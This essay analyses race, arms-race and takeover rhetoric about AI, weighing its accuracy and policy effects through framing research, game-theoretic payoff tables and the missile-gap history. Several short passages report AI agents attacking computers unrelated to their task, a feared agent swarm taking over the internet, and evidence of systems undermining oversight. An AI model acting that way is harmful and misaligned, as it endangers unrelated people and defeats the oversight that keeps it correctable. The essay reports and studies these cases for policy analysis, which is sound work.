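# AI-race and world-war rhetoric and the public understanding of AI risk

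## What counts as a distorting way to talk about AI risk

People debating the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the language of war and catastrophe. Politicians describe AI development as a race that one country must win, some executives connect it to a third world war, and some campaigners warn that machines will seize control from people. Critics object that these descriptions mislead the public and policymakers and encourage bad policy. Defenders reply that the descriptions are accurate, or that nothing milder would get attention.

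Four terms recur in the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though researchers and companies define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so a disaster from which people could recover does not count. Loss of control, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, means that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), "loss of control"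 typically refers to takeover by capable AI with goals its makers did not intend, and writers often use the phrase without explaining what control is.

### Frames

In communication research, a frame is a way of describing an issue that steers how people think about it. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold-war frame in American news, which picked out foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and a single sentence can do several. For example, "We must beat China to AGI" presents losing as the problem, the rival's progress as the cause and speed as the remedy.

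Frames can shift judgement without any falsehood. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent did. Alarming AI talk should be tested for distortion, meaning a tendency to leave its audience with false beliefs, misplaced priorities or unsupported policy conclusions. Omission alone does not count as distortion, because every frame leaves something out.

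### Race, world war and takeover

The race frame presents AI development as a contest against rivals, with a large prize for finishing first. The White House used it in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". The world-war frame presents AI, or the struggle over it, as a cause of global war. In 2017, Elon Musk called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The takeover frame presents AI itself as the adversary. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found this frame's vocabulary in one cluster of AI posts on Twitter, which centred on "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out".

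This kind of talk tends to combine a literal claim, an analogy and a forecast without distinguishing them. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes all three in its opening lines. It says that China and the United States are in a contest to harness AI, a literal claim that facts about the two countries can support or refute. It compares the contest to the nuclear arms race and the space race, an analogy whose worth depends on whether they are alike in the respects that matter. It also forecasts that AI will transform the balance of power in this century, which no present fact can verify.

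The passage uses two analogies, the space race and the nuclear arms race, which suggest different lessons. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, so the natural question was who was ahead. The nuclear arms race had no finish line, and much of the effort to manage it went into treaties that limited both sides. A reader could accept that the rivalry is real and still not know which lesson to draw.

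### The argument in four premises

The case against these frames, set out in full, needs four premises:

1. The frame implies certain claims.
2. Those claims are false, or the evidence does not support them.
3. Audiences come to believe them because of the frame.
4. The belief worsens judgement or policy.

Researchers can work out what a frame implies from its wording, and can check whether that implication is true against the facts about AI. Finding out whether people come to believe it, and whether the belief does harm, requires evidence about people and institutions, such as experiments, surveys and records of how a law came about.

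The phrase "AI arms race" is one example. An arms race, in the usual sense, is a build-up of military capability by rival states in response to each other. The defence analyst Paul Scharre applied that definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. In the version published by CNAS (2021), he added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He allowed that countries might well be racing to adopt AI across their industries, and his judgement about military spending in 2021 cannot establish whether spending five years later amounts to an arms race.

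The facts behind the takeover frame are disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios but still supports continued monitoring as systems grow more autonomous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expresses more concern, citing evidence that current systems already use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is, as well as signs since January 2025 of more advanced planning and a greater ability to undermine oversight. Critics who call takeover talk simply false and campaigners who present takeover as settled both claim more than this evidence supports.

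Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because people interpret what they read using ideas they already hold. He suggested that someone with strong civil-liberties views might reject mandatory AIDS testing even if a poll question mentioned only public health.

Many people have already picked up ideas about AI from popular media. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites one poll in which 58 percent of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media, and a 2016 American survey in which only 19 percent had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*. A person who expects machines to take over may have got that idea from films rather than from a politician or campaigner. A poll of what people believe therefore cannot show that a frame caused the belief. A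 survey experiment, which shows different messages to randomly chosen groups and compares their answers, comes much closer.

The claim that arms-race rhetoric harms policy needs its own evidence. In *AI and Arms Races*, the Center for European Policy Analysis concedes that the arms-race idea simplifies a complex matter and is a handy rhetorical device, but judges it unhelpful as a guide for policy. It worries that trying to win by hindering opponents can damage America's own ability to invest and innovate. That may be right, but quoting lawmakers who talk of a race would not establish it, since they may have wanted restrictions on opponents anyway and chosen the word afterwards.

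### False beliefs, priorities and inferences

Talk about AI risk can mislead in several ways, most plainly by creating a false belief. Someone who hears "arms race" might suppose that AI takes up a large part of the American defence budget, but Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent in an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez.

Misplaced priority is harder to spot because every belief may be true. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the international safety report, lists loss of control alongside other risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, unreliable systems and effects on jobs. Someone who hears only about takeover may learn nothing false about it and still neglect the other risks.

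Governments also have to choose which AI risks to spend money on. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Which of them has its priorities right depends largely on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree about that.

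People can draw a bad policy conclusion from a true belief even when they give that belief appropriate weight. A rival country may really be investing heavily in AI, for example, but that alone doesn't justify dropping safety testing at home. Dropping it would make sense only if testing caused a meaningful delay and that delay mattered more than the accidents testing would prevent. The word "race" makes it easy to assume both conditions without checking them.

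A true statement can still distort. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses paid workers' labels of more than 8,000 paragraphs published in the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2016. The share of AI articles that voiced fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. A headline about this increase would have been true, and many readers would have concluded from it that the newspaper had turned against AI. Yet over those thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one, and the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control.

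An exaggerated label can also leave people better informed. In the interview that Rodriguez summarised, Scharre rejects "arms race" as a description of spending, but warns that competitive pressure might push militaries to hand control to machines, and that automating nuclear command and control could create instability. Someone who had never connected AI with nuclear weapons might hear of an "AI arms race" and come away believing that armies are adopting AI in ways that could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. That person would know more than before, even though the label is wrong about budgets. The same slogan might therefore inform a newcomer and mislead a legislator, because whether a message distorts depends partly on what its audience already believed.

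### How common the frames are

The best-known count of how American news frames AI is now dated. In *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles from American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They looked for four frames: AI Competition (a race between states or companies), Killer Robots (weapons that choose targets without human supervision), Economic Gold Rush (AI as a source of vast wealth) and World Without Work (AI as a replacement for human labour).

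| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was clearly the most common of the four frames, but all four together appeared in only 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, or 2.6 percent. Most of the rest were business reporting, advertising or passing mentions. Arms-race talk was therefore only a small part of press coverage of AI, at least before 2021.

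The headline figure for Competition is also weaker evidence about geopolitics than it seems. The search counted words such as "battle" or "rivalry" near the term AI, so it included two companies fighting over engineers as well as rivalry between the United States and China. Two press-release services, PR Newswire and PRWeb, supplied 479 of the 1,702 occurrences. In the *New York Times*, Killer Robots appeared more often than Competition, 121 times to 105. The database did not include the *Wall Street Journal* or the *Washington Post*.

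The study had no categories for world war or machine takeover. Its Killer Robots category is a poor substitute because it mainly covers autonomous weapons under an army's command. It does overlap with machine takeover, since the search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", and 71 of the articles mentioned "terminator". Imbrie and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that convergence on a competitive story could undermine international work on AI standards and safety. An earlier CSET study, *Mainframes*, looked at who used the competition frame to motivate action. In the United States, the people most often associated with that use came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

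Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They used software to group words that occur in similar contexts into topics. The topics they list include "China Rising", "Military", "Dystopia" and "Existential Risk", alongside many everyday ones such as vacuum cleaners and customer service. Because they list only a selection, it shows that these themes were present but not how they rank against CSET's.

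In the interviews, professionals argued over how AI should be built, whether it is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. On that last question, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks and rarely weighed both. One software engineer said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic".

Anthis and colleagues also describe how a warning could backfire. A campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. As the message spreads, the call for regulation gets lost, and the claim that superintelligence is coming excites investors. Their best-known example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down to prevent extinction, with a critical part in the decision to start the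 company. One post by an interested party is weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers present the mechanism as plausible, not as something they measured. They interviewed English-speaking professionals recruited through LinkedIn, and they say their methods cannot support strong causal claims about how AI discourse affects its audience.

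## Whether AI development is a race

A race in the strict sense has identifiable rivals, a finish line and a large prize for finishing first. AI development has rivals, though speakers don't always mean the same ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The companies would keep competing even if China had no AI industry. Politicians who say "we" are in a race usually mean the country, and people disagree about whether that national contest has a finish line and a prize.

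### The missing finish line

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) argue that AI development is not a race. They note that the White House's AI Action Plan likens it to the space race, but military AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. Capabilities accumulate, rivals copy them, and the country that leads one year has to regain its lead the next. A lead could be decisive only if the leading country used it to disable its rival permanently. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it afterwards, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to make it submit permanently. Arbel and Tokson suspect that many people who talk of winning have not considered what it would require, and say that those who have should tell the public plainly.

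If AGI is taken as the finish line, the runner-up can still cross it, perhaps a few months later, and the winner's arrival does not in itself prevent the runner-up from getting most of the same benefits.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader that speeds up can help its pursuers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, another American AI company, has described distillation campaigns in which three Chinese firms used roughly 24,000 fraudulent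 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

These examples show that knowledge leaks, but not how much of a lead is lost as a result. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they couldn't follow closely behind. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation cuts that lead by about half. The article concedes that the evidence for the effect of distillation is thin. If the estimate is roughly right, though, leaks remove only about half of the American lead. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention two technologies in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print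 advanced chips. They count these as exceptions because both depend on factories and manufacturing skill. But frontier AI runs on chips that those machines make, so one important part of the lead depends on an industry whose knowledge leaks slowly.

Arbel and Tokson doubt the economic prize for a different reason. In social networks and operating systems, whoever gets big first has an advantage, because each new user makes the product more useful to the others. AI models show little of this effect. Users switch between them based on price and convenience, and a senior Google engineer titled an internal memo "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides. They conclude that an American lead is worth having, as it is in any competitive industry, but that it doesn't justify suspending the usual cost-benefit analysis.

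### Whether it is an arms race

"Arms race" is a narrower term for mutual military build-up. In *The Frame Problem*, a 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Heather Roff objected that AI is not a weapon and that countries compete over it in many fields besides war. Scharre objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that militaries spend little on it. According to Rodriguez, he prefers to call the relationship between the United States and China an "adoption competition".

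James Lewis, writing for CEPA, compares AI with earlier arms races: the battleship competition between Britain and its rivals in the late nineteenth century, the rearmament of several powers in the 1930s, and the superpowers' build-up of nuclear missiles during the cold war. Observers could see who was ahead in those races by counting ships or warheads, but AI has no equivalent count. One could compare researchers, investment, chips, business adoption or military systems that use AI, and Lewis remarks that an artful selection can support any story. He reads the mixed figures as showing that the United States leads, with about twice as many private-sector researchers and almost three times the investment.

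Other parts of his case look weaker now. Lewis calls AI a software tool that is "not easily made lethal". That has been harder to defend since the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He also sees no chokepoint at which one country could deny AI to another, but the 16-fold gap in computing power complicates that claim. Chinese labs have found ways to do more with fewer chips, as Lewis expected, but they have not closed the gap in chips.

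Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Growth of about 31 percent a year may suggest an arms race, but the 2024 sum was only about 0.2 percent of the total defence request. Growth alone also doesn't meet the definition of an arms race, because each side must be reacting to the other. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has at least declared an intention to race. According to Arbel and Tokson, he said that military AI "is going to be a race" and ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems.

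The fact that AI is a general-purpose technology can also support the "arms race" label. If civilian AI can guide drones and find holes in an enemy's software, private data centres add to military strength without appearing in defence budgets, which will therefore understate the build-up. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, defends the label on broadly these grounds. He expects AI to reorder the sources of military power, and thinks American and European security will depend heavily on reversing the decline of defence and industrial sectors. On that view, the arms race includes much of the economy. But a term that broad would also cover railways and electricity, and readers would no longer learn much from it about how governments are behaving. "Arms race" seems a fair description of some military programmes but a poor one of AI development as a whole.

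Two works from 2018 anticipated much of this. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They argued that the rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing, that a real race would also lead to cut corners and make conflict more likely, and that victory could concentrate power in the winner. In *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding disputed the assumption that one country's gain must be the other's loss. They argued that progress in America or China often helped the other because researchers, money and ideas moved between them. American controls on chip exports have since cut some of those ties, but the leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe suggest that ideas, at least, still move between the two countries.

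### The case that a lead compounds

Defenders of the race description can accept nearly everything above and still argue that the race has a finish line. That finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once AI systems can do AI research, the leading lab can run vast numbers of automated researchers, which sharply speeds up progress. Superintelligence would follow soon after and speed up the rest of science, including weapons research, so that a lead of months would become a technological lead of many years. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

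Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the normal pace. Such a lead would matter a great deal in cyberattack and perhaps in drones, but much less in nuclear deterrence, since a submarine launched six years ago can still destroy cities.

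Arbel and Tokson take this argument seriously but expect diminishing returns, first because each further improvement in AI has so far required a much larger increase in computing power, and also because the supply of factories and electricity will eventually limit growth. Their second reply is that rivals will catch up once the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves. This misses part of Aschenbrenner's point, since his argument only requires the rival to stay behind long enough for the leader to act. The dispute therefore depends on what a leader could do in that time.

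Opinions differ widely on whether AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could, either by finding the adversary's submarines and mobile launchers or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's answer that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Another view they report is that espionage would soon erase any advantage. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so a cyberattack can't easily reach them.

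The first step in Aschenbrenner's argument looks stronger than it did in 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He has a commercial interest in how people see his products, though he used the claim to argue for going slower. The last step, from better AI to lasting dominance over a nuclear power, is still supported only by argument.

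### Amodei's position and the replies to it

Amodei has held for years that democracies must stay ahead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and deny adversaries the means to follow. The coalition would then threaten rivals with its military superiority and offer them a share in AI's benefits until they gave up competing. This would be a way to win without conquest, although Arbel and Tokson would probably call it a threat of subordination. Amodei and Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, forecast that AI would probably become the most powerful and strategic technology in history, and saw a chance for a "historic advantage" for America and its allies (Amodei and Pottinger 2025). Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that it was rational for both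 America and China to keep pushing unless there was very strong evidence of danger. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: the speed at which AI now helps to build AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits, and as a last step governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger.

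*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Beyond that point, Chinese projects could pull ahead, run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and gain the power to "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei thus treats the lead as time that can be used for safety, as Aschenbrenner did when he wrote of using part of a lead to get safety right. Both men also use the race as a reason to go fast.

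Hawks replied that any slowdown gives the rival an opening. The same argument appears in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and President Trump answered the proposal with "whoever wins AI wins".

Bauschard accepts that America cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks the argument that a Chinese lead would bring the feared outcome skips several steps. Different countries can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, energy or the use of AI in factories. A higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which need minerals, factories, engineers and military units that know how to use them. A lead would matter, he says, if it let China mount cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. He asks people who warn of a Chinese lead to specify a gap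 of that kind and say how long it would last. He also points out that Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, yet assumes in the passages on China that it will obey whichever government owns it.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a different tension in the plan, which asks America to slow down while widening its lead through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Beijing is unlikely to see those measures as restraint. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to an earlier statement of Amodei's views, complains that he never mentions the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese response to *We Must Pace the Frontier* was to call it a "Cold War playbook".

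In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that describing the situation in aggressively adversarial terms leads to good outcomes. The two camps tend to overlook this combination of views.

Some replies accept Amodei's goal but dispute his numbers. ChinaTalk's analysis compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. If American labs hold each new model back for six more months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion based on an estimate that America has nine times China's AI computing power. He considers three ways the argument could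 fail: China might pool its computing power while American companies cannot, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The cyclist comparison becomes weaker if the leaders succeed in blocking distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but any progress they make will be their own, so an American slowdown will do less to hold them back.

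### Racing and having reason to race

Many people are plainly trying to build AI fast, but Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that this doesn't mean building it fast serves their interests. Grace imagines a room of champions playing fierce chess at an event where every prize is for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because the incentives are those of a checkers tournament, even though everyone is playing chess.

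The distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on everybody else, and to justify giving up on agreements, since the other side would supposedly lose too much by stopping. Both arguments require the incentives to be those of a race, and people can hurry even when the incentives are different. The image in Grace's title is of cities that rush to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside.

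She had set out the underlying reasoning in Time in 2023. In a classic arms race, both sides spend a fortune and neither gains, but a side that stops will lose. With AI, the winner might be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be a losing move. Whether rushing is a losing move depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and how others respond. The racers' incentives also differ from the public's. For example, whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter enormously to an investor but hardly at all to anyone else.

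A small game makes her argument precise. In it, two sides each choose to be cautious or to rush. The payoffs are invented, and larger numbers are better.

| Payoff to one side | Both cautious | It rushes alone | It is cautious, rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 10 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared disaster | 10 | 2 | −3 | −5 |

In the assurance game, the best choice depends on what a player expects the rival to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution yields 10*p* on average and rushing yields 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Caution is therefore better when *p* is above 4/7, about 0.57. A government that puts the probability at 0.7 expects 7.0 from caution and 6.1 from rushing, so it holds back. If speeches and headlines lower its estimate to 0.5, it expects 5.0 from caution and 5.5 from rushing, so it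 rushes, even if the rival's factories and laboratories have not changed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side scores more by rushing than by being cautious, whether its rival is cautious (12 to 10) or rushes (4 to 0). Both sides therefore rush, whatever they believe about each other, and get 4 each when they could have had 10 each. People who say that a country has no choice but to race have this structure in mind. A country in this position needs an enforceable agreement, and friendlier language will not help it much.

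Grace's warning corresponds to the shared-disaster game. Caution has a higher payoff than rushing when the rival is cautious (10 versus 2). It also has a higher payoff when the rival rushes (−3 versus −5), because a second rusher makes catastrophe more likely for everyone. Someone who rushes in this game has misread the payoffs, no matter how many others are rushing.

Small changes in the assumed risk can move a country from one of these games to another. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, a country that rushes alone has some chance of causing a disaster that reduces its payoff from 12 to −28. For simplicity, the other payoffs stay the same. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, the expected payoff from rushing alone falls to 10, equal to the payoff from mutual caution. At 12.5 percent it falls to 7, and the prisoner's dilemma has become the assurance game. Two officials who agree completely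 about China could therefore disagree about whether to race because one puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent and the other at 12 percent.

Grace's argument convinces only someone who believes there is a substantial risk of that kind and that it would fall on the rusher too. A lab that believes it can rush more safely than its rivals will arrive at different numbers. Grace anticipates this reasoning with the example of a crowd on thin ice, where one man thinks that if anyone is going to sprint, it should be him, because he sprints more carefully than Bob.

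### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Critics often say that talking about an AI race creates one. Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires, and argue that each country's investment signals hostile intent to the other and sets off a security dilemma. Werner (2024) describes the same loop in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* and adds that American speakers forget their Chinese audience. When AI companies warn officials in Washington that the leader in AI will dominate the world, officials in Beijing hear the warning too. A country that believes it faces permanent subjugation has every reason to catch up, and its efforts then confirm the original warning.

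This argument requires the real payoffs to form an assurance game, in which mutual caution and mutual rushing could each last once established. At the outset, each side must put the probability that the other will be cautious above 4/7. Talk must then push at least one side's estimate below 4/7. That side rushes, its rival sees this and rushes too, and both get 4 instead of 10. Each can then truthfully say that the other is racing. The argument fails without assurance payoffs, because in a prisoner's dilemma the sides would have raced without the talk, and in the shared-disaster game rushing makes no sense however likely the rival is to rush.

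Rhetoric can also encourage a race by making the prize seem larger. If a side expects to gain *x* by rushing alone, and *x* is below 10, caution is its best choice only when *p* is above 4/(14 − *x*). A government that puts *p* at 0.7 will be cautious when *x* is 7. If it is persuaded that *x* is 8.5, the threshold rises to about 0.73 and it rushes, even though its opinion of the rival hasn't changed. Phrases such as "whoever wins AI wins" seem more likely to work this way than by changing anyone's view of Chinese intentions. The New Indian Express makes a similar observation using a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In that model, winner-takes-all statements set the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. Such statements can bring about the rush they predict, but the prize may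 still not exist.

My two sides are also more alike than America and China, so the game leaves out a case that the Leuven model includes, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. The New Indian Express interprets Amodei's essay as describing that case. His remedy is to cut the laggard's supply of chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid.

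Werner's evidence for the loop is suggestive but mixed. After the United States restricted semiconductor exports, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. These look like responses to the export controls rather than to rhetoric. To blame the rhetoric, one would have to show that it led to the controls. The fund was also China's third of its kind in a decade, so the policy was older than the change in industry messaging that Werner describes.

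### The missile gap

The usual historical warning about such talk is the "missile gap", the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Based on what Soviet factories could produce, the US Air Force forecast 500 such missiles by 1960, several hundred more than America planned to deploy, according to a *Foreign Policy* article summarised in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then disproved it, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. As few as four may have been in service.

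The first half of the prophecy argument fits this history well. Americans held a false belief about a rival, and it raised the pressure to build. Talk on both sides contributed, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles he did not have. But the prophecy did not come true on schedule, as alarm in Washington did not lead the Soviet Union to build anywhere near 500 missiles by 1960.

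The correction of 1961 did not end the American build-up, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American total. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of that period, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. He was the person best placed to know the American side, and his account supports a version of the loop driven largely by uncertainty. It doesn't show that quieter politics would have prevented the arms race. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to want parity, and its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave it another.

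*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) applies the parallel to the claim that slower American development would let China win, and argues that the claim misreads Beijing's capabilities. In 1960 many Americans thought they were behind, whereas today even the alarmed mostly agree that American models lead and worry about being overtaken. That difference favours calm, but AI is also harder to monitor than missiles, which favours alarm. A satellite can count missile launchers, but a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. Outsiders can test released models but can't easily see what a rival is holding back, so an exaggerated fear about AI could last longer than the missile gap's four years.

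The political scientist Jack Snyder argues that such fears persist despite available evidence against them because of domestic politics. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of great powers that expanded until they harmed themselves, he observes that the groups that benefit from a confrontational policy are concentrated and well organised, while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. These groups trade support with one another and present the resulting policy to the public as necessary for national survival, often warning that time to act is running out. Some leaders then come to believe claims they first made for effect, which Snyder calls blowback.

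If a security dilemma is driving the AI race, two fearful governments should relax when they get good information about each other. If organised interests are behind the race talk, as Snyder's theory would suggest, it should continue regardless and vary with who stands to gain. Transformer's article gives some support for the second pattern. It traces race arguments back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while his company was facing possible regulation. But the article dates the American fear itself to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the company may have exploited a worry it did not invent.

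### Telling talk from incentives

When both countries are rushing, an onlooker cannot tell whether they are in an assurance game that went wrong or a prisoner's dilemma that went as expected, because the outcome is the same. Some people cite rising investment as proof that race talk is self-fulfilling, and others cite it as proof that the race was real all along, but it is consistent with both explanations.

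Better evidence would come from moments when the rhetoric changed and little else did. The release of DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025 changed both the rhetoric and what officials knew about Chinese ability. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Any sensible official would have revised an estimate after seeing the model, whatever Schumer said. A cleaner case would be a burst of race rhetoric in an election season, followed by new spending or a relaxed safety rule, while chip supplies and the gap between models stayed the same. Internal records would help even more. Minutes showing that a speech led officials to think the rival less cautious, and to change a decision as a result, would supply evidence the argument now mostly lacks. Such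 records from Beijing may not become public for decades.

AI companies in the United States compete hard with one another for customers and investors, without needing to see a rival lab as a threat to the nation. If development would go nearly as fast on commercial incentives alone, then talk about China can explain only the rest, such as how much governments help and how willing they are to regulate.

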